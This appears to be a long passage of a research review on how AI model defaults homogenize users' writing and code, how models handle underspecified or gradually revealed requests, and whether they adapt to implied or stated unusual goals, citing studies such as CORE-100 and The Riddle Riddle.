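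Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's preferences do, even though the AI is as good as it can be and every user chooses rationally. The results narrow further when preferences are harder to explain. If developers train the next AI on these results, its defaults become narrower still, and users with unusual preferences have to work harder to move it away from them. People who can still work without the AI limit this narrowing, because their work puts unusual preferences back into the training data.

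### What happens to people's writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how a model's defaults affect people whose culture is far from those defaults. The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The first food GPT-4o suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

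The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American piece rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right for 90.6 per cent of pieces written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent of those written with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, although the task didn't call for national dishes or festivals. The Indian writers also moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than the Americans moved towards theirs. In one pair of essays about Diwali, the writer without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while the one with suggestions wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

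The effect on what people chose to write about was less clear. Indian participants named sushi as a favourite food in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. Three of 24 Indian participants wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 5 of 36 did with them, which is nearly the same share.

The suggestions also helped the Indian writers less. They edited suggestions in 63.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for the Americans, and gained less speed from each one they accepted. But they accepted a larger share of the suggestions, which fits poorly with Castro's model, since people far from the default should have more reason to override it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people writing in a second language may find suggestions more useful. This heavier use may account for some of the convergence.

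GPT-4o had the topic and the text so far, but not the writer's location. Pizza may be a good guess across all the people who write English with such a tool, yet a poor one for people in India. Whether a guess is typical therefore depends on which users are included.

Other studies found that AI narrows some aspects of people's work and not others. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI help improved their quality and made them more alike in some respects, but more varied in perspective. AI help also made the essays more alike in depth of argument, but more specific prompts reversed this effect, as one would expect if users who convey more lose less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) looked at competitors working on shared tasks and found that their submissions became more alike in syntax, but not to a comparable degree in substance.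 Competitors have clear goals and a visible score, so they have more reason to override a default that doesn't serve them than someone who wants a passable website.

### When the assistant has the wrong picture of its users

Both mathematical models assume that the assistant knows the true distribution of preferences, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may learn from incomplete or biased data. An assistant that knows only what is typical in text can go wrong in two ways, and changing one number in the earlier example shows both.

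Suppose the text suggests that 80 per cent of users belong to one cluster, but only 30 per cent do. If the assistant guesses that cluster for everyone without asking, the average is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, whereas the opposite guess would have given 6.6. Asking one question would still give everyone 7.38, because the assistant would follow the answer. But an assistant that believes the 80 per cent figure expects 7.4 from guessing, so it skips a question that would have raised the actual average by 3.98.

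Satisfaction scores may not reveal the mistake either. Castro and colleagues show that if a default leans slightly to one side, the users it moves towards gain about as much as the others lose, so average satisfaction hardly changes even though people's work shifts. If the AI instead underestimates how varied people are, users with uncommon preferences bear almost all of the loss, because the others accept the default anyway.

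Real models' default answers do seem to lean to one side of what users want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose between responses to everyday requests that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. People's choices centred on the balanced responses, with many people on either side. The English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the side of secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. The main analysis excludes cases where people preferred an ordinary model response, which may exaggerate the gap, but the defaults are still off-centre. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' default behaviour and not to a lack of knowledge about other values.

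*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 25 models with human judgments on more than 2,000 personal dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Even where people were evenly split, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90 per cent of the time. Mode collapse could produce this pattern, but so could a sound policy of always guessing the likelier preference. The errors were clearer where people largely agreed, since even some of the leading models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of those cases.

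Models also predict poorly how opinions are distributed. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared people's answers to a survey about vaccines with three recent models' predictions. About a quarter of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models almost never predicted that answer. 43 per cent of people had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but the models predicted 5, 14 and 28 per cent.

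Even a model that can describe the distribution of answers may not act on it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models what percentage of a national group would choose each answer to a survey question, and compared these estimates with the answer each model gave when told to respond as a typical member of that group. On 37 per cent of the questions, the model gave a different answer from the one it rated most common. The two methods were about equally good at finding the group's most common answer, but the stated percentages came much closer to the real spread of opinion. An assistant needs to know that spread to judge whether a clarifying question is worth asking.

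## What do models do when a request has several readings?

A model that receives the potter's five-word request could respond in four ways. It could vary, building a shop on some attempts and leaving it out on others. It could ask whether she sells online. It could hedge by offering two versions, or by building one and stating what it assumed. Or it could commit to one reading and build that without comment.

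If a model asks a question or hedges, the user can tell that her request left something open. If the model varies its answers, she can tell only by sending the request more than once. If it commits to one reading, she gets no sign, and this seems to be what models mostly do. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models only the opening line of a longer request. On four of the six kinds of task, the models usually attempted a full answer straight away. The paper also cites an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask a follow-up question.

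In 2024, Wildenburg and colleagues created a test called DUST, in which a model judges which of two sentences leaves more unspecified. According to Laban and colleagues' summary of the results, models showed little uncertainty when interpreting underspecified sentences.

### Ten attempts, one reading

This is easy to study in programming, because researchers can run two programs and check whether they do the same thing. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, discuss a task from MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems. The task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed items, such as 3, 7.5 and "bowl". The description doesn't explain what "maximum" means for such a list. It could be the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind, or the word that comes last in the alphabet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose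 the largest number of any kind, 7.5 in this example. The developer's tests show that the intended answer was the largest whole number, 3.

Richter and Papadakis tested whether a model varies its answers to a request like this, as researchers had often assumed. They generated up to ten programs for each task, at a temperature of 0.8, and ran them on the same inputs. They clustered programs whose outputs matched on every input, and counted each cluster as one interpretation of the task. A model has undergone *semantic collapse* on an underspecified task if all the programs fall into a single cluster. The collapse is *benign* if the model's one interpretation is the intended one and *detrimental* if it is not. Someone who doesn't already know the intended answer can't tell which has happened, because the programs agree in both cases.

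A model that writes ten matching programs could still write a different one on another attempt. If it chose another reading one time in four, ten attempts would all miss it about 6 per cent of the time (0.75 to the power 10). It takes about 300 matching attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the other readings have a combined chance of less than 1 per cent. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they used ten.

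They also tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and added 164 short Python tasks from HumanEval and 182 harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Each set of problems came in its original form and in versions that other researchers had deliberately underspecified. MBPP had three such versions, one with ambiguous wording, one with missing requirements and one with contradictory instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed and were wrong.

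| Tasks | Original wording | Underspecified wording |
|---|---|---|
| **MBPP, ambiguous** | 11.1 | 23.0 |
| **MBPP, incomplete** | 11.1 | 32.3 |
| **MBPP, contradictory** | 11.1 | 49.7 |
| **HumanEval** | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | 32.4 | 31.9 |

Detrimental collapse affected 23 to 55 per cent of the underspecified MBPP tasks across all three models. The rates were also notable on the original wording, even though researchers generally regard these tasks as well specified.

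Misreading doesn't explain all of this. The rate on LiveCodeBench is high but hardly changes with the wording. Its problems are difficult, and a model that can't solve one may make the same mistake ten times. MBPP's problems are easy and the rate rises sharply when only the wording changes, so misreading is a better explanation there. In the contradictory tasks, no reader could reliably tell which of two conflicting instructions the developer meant, so wrong guesses are to be expected. But on half of these tasks, GPT-4.1-mini made the same wrong guess every time.

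Underspecified wording did make the programs disagree more on average, by a factor of 2.79, which gives the usual assumption some support. But all ten programs behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of wording. Sampling more randomly helped only a little. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, its rate of detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks fell from 15.1 to 10.3 per cent.

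### Tools that rely on disagreement

Several tools treat disagreement between a model's attempts as a sign that a request is unclear. ClarifyGPT, for example, generates several programs and asks the user a question if they behave differently. Otherwise, it returns one of them. This works for requests that a model interprets in several ways, but not for those it misreads the same way every time. A related technique, self-consistency, generates many answers and picks the most common one, so it can't correct a misreading that every answer shares.

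Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's method with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model that had access to the intended solution to play the user. Asking questions raised the share of correct programs on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still well below the 75.8 per cent achieved with the original wording. On HumanEval, the share rose from 71.4 to 82.9 per cent, close to the original 84.1. But the simulated tool returned a wrong program without asking anything on 11 to 49.7 per cent of tasks (the figures in the right-hand column of the table).

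Even when the tool did ask, it could ask about the wrong thing, because it takes its questions from the differences between the programs. Suppose every attempt at the mixed list returns the largest number of any kind, but the attempts differ on empty lists. The tool will ask about empty lists, and once the developer answers, the programs will agree and the tool will return the wrong function. After one round of questions, detrimental collapse on the MBPP variants had risen to between 37.3 and 76.5 per cent, because the questions had removed disagreements among programs that were already wrong. The share of correct programs rose as well, so the increase is less bad than it sounds.

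For much the same reason, the analyst who misunderstood "novelty in the movement" in the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues did not ask what the phrase meant. His reading made sense to him, so he did not doubt it. Agreement between a model's attempts measures how certain the model is, but it can be certain of a reading the user never had in mind.

### Unstated requirements that models meet anyway

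Committing to one reading does no harm if the default is what the user wanted, and often it is. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' mistakes, keeping only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 and omitted the rest, and automatic checkers counted how often the answers met each requirement.

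Researchers tested combinations of one model, one prompt and one omitted requirement. In 41.1 per cent of them, the model's answers met the requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The share was 70.7 per cent for formatting requirements, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers seem to have trouble predicting which requirements they need to state. When the researchers left out requirements that developers had written into their own prompts, models still met 65.2 per cent of them.

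These figures probably overstate how well defaults serve people with unusual goals. If annotators recognise a requirement as important for travel advice in general, many users probably share it. A list of 20 plausible requirements for a website would be unlikely to include the potter's wish to have no shop.

A model that meets an unstated requirement by default may stop doing so when the rest of the prompt or the model version changes. Across prompts that stated different sets of requirements, the rate at which models met an omitted requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The researchers also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that this rate fell by more than 20 points after an update for 5.9 per cent of omitted requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version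 of GPT-4o, for example, was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

Models have improved considerably since then, so the exact rates are out of date. The problem remains, because someone who has never stated a requirement may not know they depend on a default until it changes. Stating every requirement also caused problems for those earlier models, whose performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 per cent as prompts listed more of them.

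### When the missing details arrive later

People often state a wish only after they have seen a draft without it. Laban and colleagues tested whether models can still use information well when it arrives late. They took 600 complete requests, for Python functions, database queries, software commands, arithmetic problems, table captions and summaries, and split each into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

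Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or when no pieces remained. The tested model therefore got several tries, whereas a model given the whole request at once got only one.

Even so, scores in the gradual conversations were on average 39 per cent lower. When models received all the pieces together as a list, their scores were 95.1 per cent of those on the original requests, so dividing the request into pieces did not itself cause the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading a request over just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models in the main experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

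When a request came in parts, the models lost more reliability than ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored only 16 per cent lower than when the model had the whole request at once, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model nearly deterministic, still left a gap of about 30 points. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

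Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early assumptions. A model that has to answer before it is given the melting rate makes one up or ignores melting, and then builds on that answer. In conversations about code and arithmetic, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because the problems that models answer early may differ from those on which they wait. A correct answer also ends the conversation, so a first attempt that succeeds always counts as a late one.

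Two other findings suggest that earlier answers influence later ones. In code, database queries and summaries, the models' answers grew longer with each attempt, as one would expect if they were revising old drafts instead of starting again. And when the simulated user restated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved without the preceding conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, something earlier in the conversation must have lowered its score.

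Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's early answers cause most of the damage to its final answer. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In finished conversations, they replaced all of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. If the early answers had caused most of the damage, removing them should have repaired most of it, but the average score across 2,973 conversations rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

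The average effect is small, but some conversations are affected much more. Li and colleagues also chose 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7 per cent of the conversations at least one improved the result. Simply rerunning the conversations would have produced some of these improvements, though a check on one model found gains beyond that. Early assumptions therefore seem to ruin some conversations without accounting for most of the average loss. Models also appear to have trouble combining details that arrive in separate messages, even when they haven't given a wrong answer in between.

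The potter could run into both problems. If she doesn't mention until her fourth message that she sells only in person, the page may already have a cart, a checkout and a returns policy. The model might then remove the cart but keep the returns policy, or overlook her remark among the others. Unlike the simulated users, who revealed new facts but didn't point out mistakes, she can see the page and object to the cart.

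### Newer models and gradual requests

The problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent, down from 39. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger drops on four of the six tasks, even though they revealed the details in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average fell from about 91 to 48.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7 to 60.8. GPT-5.2 did worst on software commands, where its score fell from 90.2 to 35.6 per cent.

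Liu and colleagues argue that a model with incomplete information falls back on what the "average user" would want, and that a larger model would only learn this average more accurately. The argument fits the first message of a conversation, when a user with an unusual goal may have sent the same words as everyone else. It fits the last message less well, because by then the simulated user has supplied every detail. Their proposed remedy also suggests that the conversation already contained usable details. When a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, following general guidelines drawn from a few past examples, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure what an average user would want from any of these tasks, so the experiment can't show that the wrong answers were typical.

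Training can at least partly correct models' tendency to answer too early. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait until it had the whole request and then answer as if the request had come in a single message. Its score on gradually revealed tasks rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent.

### Different models, the same defaults

A user who suspects that a model has misread her request might try another model, but this helps only if the second model has different defaults. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh sent 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word replies. Any tree would have been correct, but 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". The models were about as unanimous in answering "hammer" when asked for a tool and "rose" when asked for a flower. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least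 80 per cent of the replies. Asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

Models that avoided the most common answer tended to give the second most common one. For example, 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of 20 of the same categories around 2004. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. For trees, 31 per cent of the students began with oak. The exercises differed, since the students wrote lists and each model answered eight times. Counting only each model's most frequent answer didn't narrow the gap. In the 14 categories with full data, the top answer then came from 75 per cent of models and 34 per cent of students.

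The models' favourite answers are usually not the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. The models' top answer was also the most frequent English word among all the answers they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. If these defaults come from what is typical in text, they must depend on more than how often each word appears. Perhaps writers tend to choose a carrot when they want an example of a vegetable.

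The models' favourite answers are not always typical among users either. Two-thirds of the American students named the United States when asked for a country, but the models named it in only two of 820 answers and more often chose Japan, France or Canada.

Models differ in how conventional their answers are. Parikh scores each model by the average *surprisal* of its answers. An answer's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, estimated from how often the other models gave it. An answer with a probability of one half scores 1, and each further point halves the probability. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, averaging 1.00. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, averaging 5.30, which corresponds to answers that the other models would give about one time in 40. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to be more conventional than their predecessors, while several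 of Anthropic's recent models are less so.

The answer "oak" does little harm, and agreement on one-word answers doesn't show that models agree as closely about websites. But where models do share a default, asking a second model has the same weakness as asking the first one again. If three assistants each include a shop in the potter's website, their agreement is weak evidence that her message called for one.

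Models can give the same few answers even when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked the 44 models in the earlier version to name an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian, and the three most common fruits made up 84 per cent.

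## Do models adapt when an unusual goal is implied, stated or shown?

The potter can signal in three ways that she wants something different from most people who ask for a studio website. She can imply it by remarking that she loves it when people see where the pots are made, state it by writing "no online sales", or show it by giving the model a few pages she likes. In each case, this information still has to outweigh the model's tendency to give the usual answer.

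Researchers mostly study whether models adapt to unusual goals by using puzzles and requests for everyday advice, because these have right answers. The requests resemble common ones but differ in some detail that makes the common answer wrong. The people asking rarely have unusual goals in the strict sense.

### Implied: walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kevin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Kevin had left it unstated that the car must be at the car wash, as almost anyone would.

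A model may correctly recommend driving to a car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving for any errand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these reasons by asking a second question in which the car is not needed. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. Only a model that takes the car into account will change its answer.

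They call the difference *selectivity*:

*S* = P(drive, when the car has to be there) − P(drive, when it doesn't)

A model that always answers both questions correctly scores 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking also scores 0. Ordinary accuracy on the car wash question is only the first term, so a model that always recommends driving would get full marks on it.

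Li and colleagues first tested seven open-weight models, so they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to drive. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would not affect its answer about the car wash. But in all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands, and driving was only somewhat more likely for the car wash throughout. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

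Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away, although it was no more sensitive than the other models to the need to bring the car. On average, changing the errand from coffee to the car wash multiplied its odds of "drive" over "walk" by about 12. The same change multiplied Qwen3-32B's odds by about 18, but Qwen3-32B still recommended walking because its default preference for walking was much stronger. For coffee 10 metres away, it rated "walk" thousands of times as likely as "drive", compared with only about 2.5 times for GPT-OSS-120B. A model can therefore respond to an implied requirement and still give the usual answer if its default is strong enough.

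The car wash seems to be an especially hard case. Li and colleagues also wrote HOB, a set of 500 everyday questions, and tested 14 models on it. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, the models averaged 84.2 per cent correct. They did worst, at 61.5 per cent, when some object had to be at the destination. They scored 82 to 93 per cent for requirements such as a shop being open or a service being on offer.

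### Requirements that aren't there

HOB's paired questions differed by about ten words on average, so Li and colleagues built a stricter set called CORE-100. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version. HOB's car wash scenario failed this validation even after a rewrite.

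Ten models then chose between two actions, seven times for each version. The table shows how often each model chose the *constraint-heavy* action, which is the one that satisfies the hidden requirement. In the car wash example, that action is driving.

| | Chose it when the requirement applied (%) | Chose it when the requirement didn't apply (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
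| **DeepSeek R1** | 96 | 12 | 0.84 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 99 | 19 | 0.80 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 94 | 23 | 0.71 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 90 | 25 | 0.65 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 87 | 24 | 0.64 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
| **Human raters** | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model more selective than the human raters, and the difference was slight. The human figure is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios qualified.

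All ten models acted on a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the action that met the requirement even after the requirement was removed. Some of its correct answers may reflect a cautious default rather than an inference from the user's words. The default in these scenarios was often the careful option, which complicates the idea that models fall back on the obvious answer and overlook what people imply.

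Models still missed some requirements, mostly of the car wash type, where something had to be at the destination. In these 16 scenarios, the ten models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other type. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car and the shop was across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. Across all 16 scenarios, GPT-5.4 was right 47 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

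Results on the same pairs cast doubt on simple fixes. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list, before answering, the conditions its answer had to meet, the share of HOB questions it got right on all ten attempts rose from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. But on CORE-100, the same instruction reduced its selectivity by 0.04. Another instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource was missing. DeepSeek R1 then chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often in cases where it wasn't needed, and hardly improved in cases that required it. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the main analysis produced a statistically reliable gain, of 0.04.

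These results make one-sided tests harder to interpret. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a short framework for reasoning through a problem. When the same framework was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The surrounding text clearly affects the answer, but the test had no gift card version, so it is unclear whether the framework made the model consider the car or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

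Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The tasks include numbers, which make them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead on 54.8 per cent of them. The researchers had kept rewriting tasks until a strong model failed, so this result is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. On 44 per cent of the tasks, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried on regardless. Models could also often supply the missing common sense when asked about it separately. A model can therefore have the relevant knowledge, and even mention it, without changing its answer.

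The potter's remark about visitors is a weaker hint than any of these. A car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but a studio that welcomes visitors may well sell online too. If a model leaves out the shopping cart after reading her remark, that alone doesn't show that it understood her, because it might do the same for any request that mentions a studio visit, including one from a potter who wants both visitors and online sales.

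### Stated: when the request looks like a familiar problem

Stating the missing fact solved most of the problem in CORE-100. When Li and colleagues added a clause that gave the reason but not the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", all ten models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Scout, which had made the most errors, improved by 16 percentage points. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference, so the gain came from the clause's content, not its length.

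Models are less likely to follow a stated condition when it contradicts something that appeared many times in their training data. In a famous puzzle, each pair of rabbits keeps breeding, and the number of pairs after each month follows the Fibonacci sequence. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the puzzle so that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway. Another puzzle was explicitly described as not being the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that description as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

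Jang and colleagues collected 164 such problems. They made 84 by adding unusual conditions to competition mathematics questions, and 80 by altering ten well-known puzzles so that the answers became simple. They identified three patterns in the reasoning that went wrong:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers one reading after another and abandons the straightforward one.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the user made a typing or translation error.
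- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

To separate these failures from simple misreading, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning took the stated conditions into account, then calculated accuracy among the attempts that passed. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3 per cent on this measure with its reasoning mode off and 38.3 per cent with it on, even though reasoning raised the share of attempts that passed the check from 84.2 to 96.3 per cent.

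The reasoning version scored lower in every puzzle comparison, but the size of the drop varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than one point, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80.0 to 65.9 per cent. On the altered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score hardly changed. Difficulty did not explain the low scores on altered questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 75.4 per cent on the original AIME questions and 33.3 per cent on the altered ones.

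Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning became more like the original solution as it went on. Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME questions from 33.3 to 53.7 per cent, but lowered its score on the originals from 75.4 to 31.1 per cent. Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors helped less, raising its score on the altered questions to between 38.2 and 45.3 per cent, depending on the wording.

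Jang and colleagues accept that input distrust isn't wrong in itself. People make typing errors, and an odd word in a famous puzzle may well be one. But input distrust works against anyone who wants something unusual, because the more surprising a condition is, the more it looks like a mistake.

Psychologists use *mental set* to mean sticking with a method that has worked before when a better one is available. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to induce this in three older models by giving them sums that needed a long method, then sums with a shortcut. With only six sums in each condition, the results are hard to interpret, but the earlier sums mostly improved accuracy and didn't change the number of steps. The habits that Jang and colleagues found came from training, not from earlier problems in the same conversation.

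### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026), by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, compared models with people on questions that look like riddles but aren't. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. Nine models answered every question in 30 such pairs ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

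| | Genuine riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| **Average of nine models** | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| **People** | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The other six models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 397B. On the altered riddles, 90.8 per cent of the models' errors came from looking for a trick.

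The comparison may favour people unfairly, since anyone who takes every question at face value will do well on the altered riddles and badly on the genuine ones. Li's method of subtraction helps with this too. People looked for a trick in 63.3 per cent of genuine riddles and 11.6 per cent of altered ones, a difference of 51.7 percentage points. The models did so in 82.7 and 49.7 per cent, a difference of 33 points. On average, then, people adapted better to the question, and their advantage didn't come only from a more convenient default. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, adapted better than people, with a difference of about 94 points.

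Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is fairly direct evidence that models can give an answer that is typical in text instead of the one the wording calls for, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that memorisation does not always have this effect.

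Looking for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle could be reasonable, because nearly all such questions have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are still responding to a question's form rather than its content. Either way, the effect on a user with an unusual goal is the same. The model has learned what people usually mean by words like hers, and it assumes that meaning even when she has written something else.

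None of the nine models used a reasoning mode, so long reasoning can't be the only cause of this kind of error. Earlier models also had this problem. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved almost all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the memorised solution.

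A new rule of arithmetic is less likely than these puzzles to look like a mistake or a trap. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models with instructions to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14. One model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and the other's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent, and they tended to go back to the standard order. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found similar lapses in leading models when instructions went against the conventions of their training, and argues that real users make such requests too.

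The potter's "no online sales" is much easier to follow because it doesn't contradict a famous text and plenty of websites have no shop. The evidence gives little reason to think a current model would ignore it. She is more likely to have trouble if her whole request closely resembles a standard one and the unusual part is a single word that could be mistaken for an error.

### Shown: learning from a person's examples

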